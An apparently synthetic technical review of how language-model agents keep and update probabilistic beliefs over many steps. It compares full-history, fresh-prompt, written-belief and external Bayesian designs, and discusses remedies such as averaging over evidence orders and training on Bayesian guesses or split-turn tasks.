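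A fresh prompt discards the model's own work, so the model may have to repeat a long calculation, or it may rerun a failed search because the prompt doesn't include the reason it dropped that lead. Adding a list of past actions, without the conclusions drawn from them, fixes the problem of repeated searches and makes the prompt only slightly longer. The similar design that Feng and colleagues tested for diagnosis helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not the other four models.

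This design is failing if beliefs jump between steps by more than the new evidence can explain, or if shuffling undated results changes the answer. The jumps usually come from random variation, which averaging several answers reduces. Sensitivity to order suggests that the model is paying uneven attention to a long list.

### Passing on a written belief

To keep prompts short, the program can discard the old evidence and pass on only what the model wrote about it. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of this that calls the model twice per step. In the first call, the model reads the instructions, its last belief, its last action and the result of that action, then writes a new belief. In the second, it reads only the instructions and the new belief, then chooses its next action. The beliefs are ordinary text and don't have to include probabilities. In the word game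 Wordle, a belief might list the letters ruled out and those whose positions are known.

An agent like this could do worse than one with the full history because writing beliefs distracts the model or because the beliefs leave out something important. To tell these explanations apart, Lidayan and colleagues added a control in which the model writes the same kind of beliefs but still sees the full history.

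ABBEL was first tested with Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3, without extra training, on 40 tasks in each of five environments. Success fell by up to 17% for Gemini, 58% for R1 and 50% for V3 compared with giving the models the full history. Where the loss was large, ABBEL generally also did worse than the control, so the missing history was at least part of the cause.

Errors in the beliefs were most common in Wordle and Mastermind (a game of guessing a four-digit code), which both require exact reasoning about every clue. The other three environments were Twenty Questions, guessing a city, and diagnosing a customer's technical problem.

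One Mastermind game shows how an error gets into a belief. The code was 4518, and R1 guessed 4517. The feedback was that three digits were correct and in the right place. Of the codes still on R1's list, 4518, 4527 and 4537 fitted that feedback. But R1 also used feedback from a guess it had never made, concluded that the 7 must be right, and dropped 4518, keeping only 4527 and 4537. The next prompt didn't include the old guesses, so R1 couldn't detect the mistake at that step. Models did correct themselves when a later clue contradicted the belief, but by then they had wasted turns.

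By step 20, V3's beliefs averaged 21% of the length of the full history, R1's 27% and Gemini's 52%. In Twenty Questions and the city game, Gemini's beliefs were longer than the history because it copied every answer and added commentary. Gemini's losses may have been smaller partly because it kept more of the record, although the extra length gave it no clear advantage over R1 in Twenty Questions.

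Lidayan and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on three other tasks: finding a three-character lock combination, writing a program after questioning a simulated user, and answering up to 16 questions by searching a database.

| | Whole history | ABBEL | ABBEL with extra training on beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lock: wrong guesses, before training** | 12.8 | 14.1 | |
| After training | 9.7 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
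| Longest context, in tokens | 2,050 | 1,050 | 800 |
| **Program: tests passed, before training** | 28.3% | 26.4% | |
| After training | 51.9% | 45.5% | 47.9% |
| Longest context, in tokens | 1,408 | 420 | 601 |
| **16 questions: correct answers, before training** | 0.40 | 1.62 | |
| After training | 3.63 | 3.44 | 3.45 |
| Longest context, in tokens | 9,613 | 1,039 | 729 |

All the trained versions learned from success on the task. Those in the last column also received a reward or penalty for the beliefs themselves. For the lock, a program computed which characters were still possible in each position and rewarded beliefs that matched. For the programming task, the reward was higher when the model could better predict the user's last message from its new belief. For the 16 questions, the model received a penalty for long beliefs.

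Training on success alone left a gap on the lock and programming tasks. Rewarding accurate beliefs closed it on the lock task but only narrowed it in programming. The paper's headline figures for the programming gap, a fall from 21% to 8%, seem to mix two measures. The gap fell from 12% to 8% in the share of tests passed, and from 20% to 9% in the share of programs that passed every test.

On the 16 questions, ABBEL nearly matched the model with the full history while using about a tenth of the context. Search results are long and only a few words in them matter, so a short note can replace most of the text. Before training, ABBEL did far better than the full-history model, but that may have little to do with memory. The untrained full-history model never used more than about 1,540 tokens on average, so it probably stopped searching early.

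The length penalty barely changed accuracy on the 16 questions, but short notes can still be wrong. One question was whether the building at 200 West Street was taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue. In its note, the model compared 888 7th Avenue with "110 West 7th Street" instead of 200 West Street, and later steps had no search results to check the note against.

Murphy's revised paper also tested a belief-only version of the forecaster, which kept only the question, the latest belief, and the latest action with its result. Its results did not clearly differ from those with the full history for any model. The forecaster took at most ten steps, and losing a minor detail is less likely to spoil a forecast than a Mastermind guess.

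In the medical case, if the note contains only "40%" when the rerun arrives, the model has no record that this blood sample has already been counted, and it will probably end near 92%. The number alone lacks prior sufficiency because the rerun's result depends on the earlier one. If the note contains "40%, including a positive blood test on sample 1", the model can still reach 67%. A written belief should therefore list the evidence it already includes and where each piece came from.

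The builder can check for failure by giving the model the full record at a sample of steps and comparing its answer with the one based on the note. Facts that appear in the note but not in the record are also warning signs, as are repeated questions. These checks require keeping the full record, even if the model doesn't normally read it. Murphy's agent saves full web pages to files and puts only short extracts in the prompt. When the agent needs more, a cheaper model reads the chosen files and summarizes them.

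### Calculating the belief outside the model

In the last design, ordinary code stores a list of hypotheses and their probabilities. When a result arrives, the code prompts the model for the likelihood of that result under each hypothesis, then updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. The model doesn't have to keep track of the probabilities or do the arithmetic, and the prompt needn't grow as results accumulate.

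The code can still get the medical case wrong. If it uses the probabilities of a positive blood test in people with and without the disease, it will apply a ratio of 9 to the rerun and end at 92%. To reach 67%, it must detect that both tests used the same sample and use the probabilities of a second positive given the first. Someone has to build that rule into the program, whereas a model that sees all five results might account for the shared sample without being told to.

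The code also can't consider a hypothesis that isn't on its list. Suppose there are only two hypotheses on the list, and a result has a probability of 0.1% under the first and 0.01% under the second. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the first a probability of 91%, even though neither explains the result well. If the evidence is repeatedly improbable under every hypothesis, that suggests the right one is missing. Probabilities that quickly approach 0% or 100% suggest overstated likelihoods or evidence counted twice.

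BED-LLM, which Filbry and colleagues rebuilt for Twenty Questions, asks the model to suggest candidates that fit the answers so far instead of using a fixed list. The model sometimes suggests one that contradicts an earlier answer, such as a bat when the user has said the animal can't fly. So BED-LLM checks every candidate against each past question and answer, and removes any that don't fit before it chooses the next question. But a mistaken check can remove the right animal. Filbry and colleagues found no clear advantage over a single prompt.

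AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for surprising patterns in datasets, uses a different calculation. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, ask a model many times whether a hypothesis is true, first without the results of an experiment and then with them. For GPT-4o, they ask 30 times in each round. If n is the number of questions per round, and the model answers "true" k₁ times before the results and k₂ times after, then

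$$\text{updated belief} = \frac{1 + k_1 + k_2}{2 + 2n}$$

To check whether this step was necessary, Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan. Its initial belief was 0.96. After they showed it 25 supporting facts and 25 contradicting ones, its belief fell to 0.51, as if it had no background knowledge on the subject. Combining the two rounds with the formula gives about 0.74.

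GPT-4o failed to combine its prior with the evidence, but 0.74 isn't the Bayesian answer either. If the two sets of facts are equally strong, they cancel out, and the belief should stay at 0.96. The formula gives the two rounds equal weight however strong the evidence is. If the model answers "true" 30 times, then "false" 30 times after a conclusive refutation, the updated belief is 31/62, or 0.50. Asking 60 times after the refutation would lower it to 0.34 with no new evidence. The formula may be good enough for finding results that change the model's belief, which is AutoDiscovery's purpose in using it, but an agent that needs accurate probabilities should use likelihoods.

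Even passing likelihoods between steps doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In Murphy's revised paper, letting the model write its own updates scored better than applying Bayes' rule to its estimated likelihoods, even with the exponent that weakens each update. The estimated likelihoods may have been wrong.

Calculating the probability outside the language model worked better when the numbers came from data. Some of Murphy's questions asked whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on a later date than on the day of the forecast. The system answers these without the language model, using about 14 years of readings from the same time of year, within ten days of the later date. If k of the n readings were higher than the temperature on the day of the forecast, the probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2), the same formula as for the coin of unknown bias. This method scored 59.1,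 compared with 50 for always answering 50% and 51.0 for Cassi, a leading rival system. Giving the readings directly to the language model did worse.

### Which design to use

When an agent's evidence fits comfortably in one prompt, the safest starting point is usually a fresh prompt with all the evidence in it. The model can then see links between pieces of evidence without seeing earlier answers that might mislead it. The table lists conditions that favor each design and shows whether each is supported by an experiment or by reasoning alone.

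| Design | Conditions that favor it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history | Later steps need the model's earlier calculations or plans | Reasoning |
| Whole history with written beliefs | The agent forecasts events from web searches, using a model that benefits from written beliefs | Experiment: two Gemini models gained, GPT-5.4 did not |
| Fresh prompt | Earlier answers add nothing that the current evidence lacks | Experiment: Zeng and Zhang's intensive-care estimates, with weak predictions and small models |
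| Fresh prompt | Pieces of evidence may depend on one another in ways nobody has listed | Reasoning |
| Written belief | The evidence is long, little of it matters, and the builder can train the model | Experiment: ABBEL's database questions |
| Written belief | One lost detail won't ruin the answer | Experiment in part: untrained models made most belief errors in Wordle and Mastermind, and the belief-only forecaster showed no clear loss |
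| Outside calculation | Past data give the probabilities directly | Experiment: Murphy's temperature questions |
| Outside calculation | The hypotheses are few and fixed, and someone must be able to audit every update | Reasoning |

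## Reducing the difference by reordering, prompting and training

Changing the prompt takes very little work but has helped only a little so far. Telling Qwen3-8B to distrust an earlier assessment barely reduced that assessment's influence, and recapping a split instruction at the end closed only about half of the gap.

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried several other prompts on a flight-booking task. A simulated traveler has fixed but hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the researchers show the model three flights, it recommends one, and they tell it which one the traveler chose. After each round, they test it on new sets of three flights. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, picked the traveler's choice 37% of the time after one round and still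 37% after five, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

Asking Gemma to think step by step raised this to 39%, and adding its own estimate of the traveler's preferences to the prompt gave 38%. When the earlier rounds of the conversation showed only correct recommendations, Gemma scored 36%, so its own earlier mistakes were not what held it back. Even when the prompt described the preferences that exact Bayesian inference implied, Gemma scored only 38%, so it also had trouble using a good belief to choose. Newer models gained far more from written reasoning in the invented-protein task, where the prompt gave them every probability they needed.

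### Averaging over several orders

When the order of the evidence carries no information, a researcher can write several prompts with the same evidence in different orders, run each in a separate conversation, and average the answers. This works with any model and needs no training.

The earlier model that discounts old beliefs shows what averaging can and can't fix. These are its final beliefs for the three possible orders of the draws:

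| Order | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red, blue | 0.373 | 0.592 |
| Red, blue, red | 0.712 | 0.671 |
| Blue, red, red | 0.983 | 0.728 |
| Average of the log-odds | 0.689 | 0.666 |
| Correct answer | 0.847 | 0.700 |

The average is the same whichever order the draws came in, so the order gap falls from 0.136 to zero. But the answer is still too low, because averaging gives every draw only 81% of its proper weight. Averaging doesn't change the answer of the "half-strength" model, which is 0.604 in every order.

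Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, prove a general version of this. Let q_σ be the model's probabilities for order σ, q̄ their average over the orders, and p\* the reference posterior. Then

$$\underset{\sigma}{\text{average}}\; \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, q_\sigma) = \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, \bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The left side is the average error of a single order. Averaging removes J and leaves the rest. In the example, the average probability is 0.664, and the equation reads 0.0096 = 0.0030 + 0.0066, so averaging removes about two-thirds of the error. The average is never worse than a randomly chosen order would be on average, but a lucky order can beat it. Here, two of the three orders came closer to 0.70.

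Averaging the log-odds has the same guarantee, but a single answer of 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds, which makes the average infinite too. Small models often give such answers, so averaging the probabilities is safer.

When there are too many orders to run, an alternative is to average the results of one order and its reverse, which takes only two runs. For the discounting model, this cuts the order gap to about 0.008. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that doing the same with the options of multiple-choice questions mainly made answers change less often, partly because models settled on the same wrong option.

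Sampling more orders gets expensive. In the hypothetical agent from the last section, the fresh prompt at step 20 has 6,500 tokens, so reading it in 16 orders takes 104,000 tokens, nearly as many as the full-history agent reads over all 20 steps. Shuffling the prompt also loses most of the discount for text the provider has already processed.

The gains in real tests vary. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 exam questions, each with eight worked examples in 16 random orders. Averaging over the orders left accuracy at about 70%. It improved the log loss, which is based on the probability the model gives the right answer, only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. The model got 359 questions wrong after averaging, and it had answered 319 of them wrong in every order.

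Worked examples aren't evidence about a hypothesis, but the researchers also tested 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence each. On these questions, averaging raised the typical probability of the right answer by about 11% of its value for Qwen2.5-7B and 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Predictable Compression Failures* (2025), which describes a test with the same number of questions and 16 orders, also tracks a low estimate across the orders. This is useful because an average of 70% doesn't show whether every order gave about 70% or the results ranged from 40% to 95%.

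A researcher with access to a model's internals can reduce order sensitivity without extra runs. Chlon and colleagues changed the position numbers that the model uses to locate each token, so that every example seemed to start in the same place. This cut the variance between orders by a factor of 21 but made the answers slightly less accurate, raising the log loss from 0.616 to 0.636. In a task where the first example did matter, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

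### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian assistant

Training might fix errors that occur in every order, which averaging can't do. Qiu and colleagues use Bayesian teaching, which trains a language model to copy the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. The program starts by treating 624 possible sets of a traveler's flight preferences as equally likely. After each round, it rules out the sets that don't fit the traveler's choice and uses the rest to recommend a flight. Its recommendations are often wrong in the early rounds but reach 81% accuracy after five.

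The training data were 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each possible traveler. Training took about an hour per model on four H100 chips. For comparison, the researchers trained models on conversations in which the assistant always recommended the right flight. The table shows percent accuracy after the fifth round.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flights:** before training | 37 | 38 | 37 |
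| Trained on correct answers | 61 | 62 | 53 |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 76 | 75 | 68 |
| **Flights, chosen from stated beliefs:** before training | 48 | 47 | 34 |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 72 | 72 | 36 |
| **Hotels:** before training | 37 | 41 | 36 |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 66 | 65 | 59 |
| **Web shopping:** before training | 54 | 59 | 43 |
| Trained on Bayesian guesses | 73 | 70 | 69 |

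The Bayesian guesses worked better than the correct answers, even though many of them were wrong. A likely reason is that nobody could work out the correct answer in the first rounds, whereas the program's guess always followed from the evidence in the conversation. Random mistakes didn't have the same effect. When the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%.

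The skill partly transferred to tasks that the models had not trained on. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, so improvement there is not surprising. Web shopping is a harder test because it uses real product descriptions and has no exact Bayesian solution. Models trained directly on shopping reached 81% to 84%, so the models trained on flights got a good part of the possible gain but not all of it.

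When the travelers were real people, the trained models improved from round to round, while the original models did not. Accuracy was lower for all the models and for the Bayesian program, because people's choices often contradicted the preferences they had stated. When simulated travelers chose at random between 10% and 60% of the time, the trained Gemma did better than the program it had learned from. Random choices probably affect the program more because a single one can make it rule out the traveler's true preferences.

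The stated beliefs in the table are the models' ratings of the traveler's preferences, from which the researchers calculated a recommendation. Training made Gemma's and Llama's ratings much more useful, but not Qwen's, although Qwen's direct recommendations improved by 31 points. A developer who needs a model to report its beliefs should therefore test those reports separately from its choices. The researchers never gave the trained models the same evidence in a single prompt, so the experiment can't show whether training narrowed the batch–sequential gap.

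### How the trained model forms its belief

Tsvilodub and colleagues examined the inner workings of these trained models in October 2026. Their main measure was "Bayes accuracy", how often a model's recommendation matches the Bayesian program's. Gemma's Bayes accuracy was 84% after training on Bayesian guesses and 69% after training on correct answers.

Shuffling the first four rounds didn't reliably change this score for either version. This is encouraging, but an average can stay the same while individual recommendations change in both directions. Both versions did equally well, so there is no reason from this result to prefer Bayesian guesses to correct answers for reducing order sensitivity.

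Training on Bayesian guesses seems to have brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Qiu and colleagues found that the version trained this way gave its chosen flight an average probability of 74% and was right 76% of the time. The version trained on correct answers was almost as confident, at 72%, but was right only 61% of the time.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the model updates and stores a belief after each round, or computes its belief in one pass from all the earlier choices when it has to answer. They used attention masks, which block some tokens from using information from others. Each mask leaves open the connections that one of these methods would need.

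| Mask | What the model can use for its fifth recommendation | Bayes accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 84% |
| One-pass | All the earlier flights and choices, but earlier recommendations can't draw on earlier choices | 68% |
| Step-by-step | The latest choice directly, and older ones only through what later rounds stored | 56% |
| Random, blocking as many tokens | Varies | 28–38% |

The one-pass mask lowered the score by 16 percentage points (19% of the original score) and the step-by-step mask by 28 (33%). The researchers conclude that the model works more like the one-pass method. This fits another of their experiments, in which they tried to change the model's belief by overwriting its internal activations. Changing one token position in one layer had no effect on the recommendation. They had to change 33 positions across eight layers, which suggests that the model doesn't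 store its belief in one place.

The mask test is weaker evidence than it appears. The model had never trained with blocked connections, so some of the drop in its score may come from the disruption itself. The step-by-step mask also hides more of the evidence from the final recommendation, which would hurt any model that stores beliefs imperfectly. A score of 56% also doesn't prove that the model stored a belief, because the latest choice alone is informative. The Bayesian program predicts the traveler's choices 58% of the time after a single round. Training separate models with each mask in place would be a fairer test. The difference between the masks was also smaller for Llama and Qwen.

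The result still gives developers a reason to keep the earlier choices in the prompt, because a model that relies on rereading them may do badly if it has only its last belief to work from.

The paper's title says that these models are as Bayesian as their beliefs allow. To test this, Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated each model's belief from its activations and had the Bayesian program choose a flight based on that estimate. For Gemma, this choice matched the program's usual recommendation 86% of the time, barely more often than Gemma's own choices did (84%). Most of Gemma's remaining error therefore came from its belief rather than from how it used that belief. For Qwen, the same procedure raised agreement from 73% to 80%, so the title fits Qwen less well.

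### Penalizing order differences during training

A developer can also train a model to give the same answer in different orders. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* includes such a penalty in a larger training method. The model reads reports bearing on a yes-or-no question, and the prompt says which reports are new observations and which only repeat earlier ones. If z is the model's log-odds for "yes", and A and B are two new observations, the order penalty is

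$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{order}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho\!\left(z_i^{AB} - z_i^{BA}\right)$$

where N is the number of cases, and ρ grows with the square of small differences and in proportion to large ones. A model that always answered 50% would have no order penalty, so the method also rewards correct probabilities. Two more penalties apply when a repeated report changes the answer and when a new observation changes it by the wrong amount.

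The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-4B with and without some of these penalties. All values are errors in log-odds, where 0.04 is about one percentage point for a belief near 50%.

| Training | Order gap | Drift after eight repeats | Error in the size of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities, and no change after repeats | 0.118 | 0.098 | 0.586 |
| The same, plus updates of the right size | 0.043 | 0.075 | 0.411 |
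| The same, plus the order penalty | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.406 |

Most of the improvement in order consistency came before the researchers added the order penalty. Training the model on how far each new observation should move its belief, with extra examples that combined observations, cut the order gap by nearly two-thirds. Adding the order penalty reduced the gap by another 16% but increased drift by 27%. However, each version was trained only once. In three runs of the full method on another test set, drift ranged from 0.062 to 0.108, so the increase of 0.02 could be chance.

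The drift matters for stepwise updating because each repeated report quoted the model's own previous answer. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B only on correct probabilities, eight repeats moved its log-odds by an average of 1.01, enough to take a belief from 50% to 73%. The full method cut this to 0.09, but it produced slightly less accurate probabilities than the simpler training when the test used unfamiliar priors and accuracy records. The method also requires knowing which reports are repeats, which is often unclear in real conversations.

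### Training on evidence split over turns

Current models still lose accuracy when they receive a task in pieces. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) measured an average loss of 36.3 percentage points across eight models, although GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy on programming tasks. Extra discussion that left the task unchanged lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points.

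Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, found losses of 19 to 65 points in two small Qwen models, then trained the models on math problems that a language model had split into pieces. At each turn, the Qwen model reads the question, its own notes and one new piece, then rewrites the notes in at most 256 tokens. At the end, it answers from the question and the notes alone. It gets a reward only if the final answer is correct, and this reward applies equally to every note it wrote. Training took 30 to 35 hours per run on two A100 chips.

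The table shows accuracy when the models worked from their notes. They trained only on the school math problems.

| | 1.5B model, before → after | 4B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| School math | 20% → 80% | 37% → 88% |
| Harder math | 33% → 55% | 26% → 64% |
| Harder math, two irrelevant pieces between turns | 29% → 29% | 23% → 54% |
| Harder math, four irrelevant pieces between turns | 28% → 29% | 20% → 44% |

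Some of the larger model's gain may come from learning to answer briefly. The model reasons at length before answering, and the researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens. The untrained model scored only 5% on the harder problems with a 512-token limit, compared with 26% with the 1,024-token limit.

Irrelevant text remained a weakness, but mixing some into the training problems helped. The larger model then scored 57% with four irrelevant pieces between turns. It also improved at answering questions about long documents, though it hadn't been trained on them.

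Even when they could see the full history, models trained with notes scored 15 to 36 points higher than models trained on the full history. In the ABBEL experiments, by contrast, models that learned to write beliefs from success alone did slightly worse than those with the full history. Luo and colleagues measured only whether the final answers were right, so their results do not show whether the training would improve stated probabilities or reduce order sensitivity.

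Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, train a model to match its own batch answers. They first teach it to wait or ask for missing details until it has every piece. On its own, this makes the model wait too often. They then run the same problem in two ways. The original model, as the teacher, reads all the pieces in one prompt, while the model in training reads them over several turns, with its own replies in between. The training reduces

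$$\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t\in Y} D_{\text{JS}}\!\left(p_t^{\text{batch}},\, p_t^{\text{conversation}}\right)$$

where Y is the set of token positions in the final answer, and D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two versions' next-token probabilities are.

Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this closed between 75% and 100% of the gap on school math. For a model that scored 86% with the joined pieces and 60% in conversation, closing 75% of the gap would raise the conversation score to about 80%. With a little extra training, the models also recovered most of their losses on database queries and calls to software tools. Their single-prompt accuracy stayed about the same.

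Of these remedies, this one targets the batch–sequential difference most directly, and it doesn't require knowing the reference posterior. But it trains the model to match its own batch answers. If the model underreacts to evidence in a single prompt, as the half-strength reasoner does, matching that answer over several turns will make its answers consistent but just as wrong.
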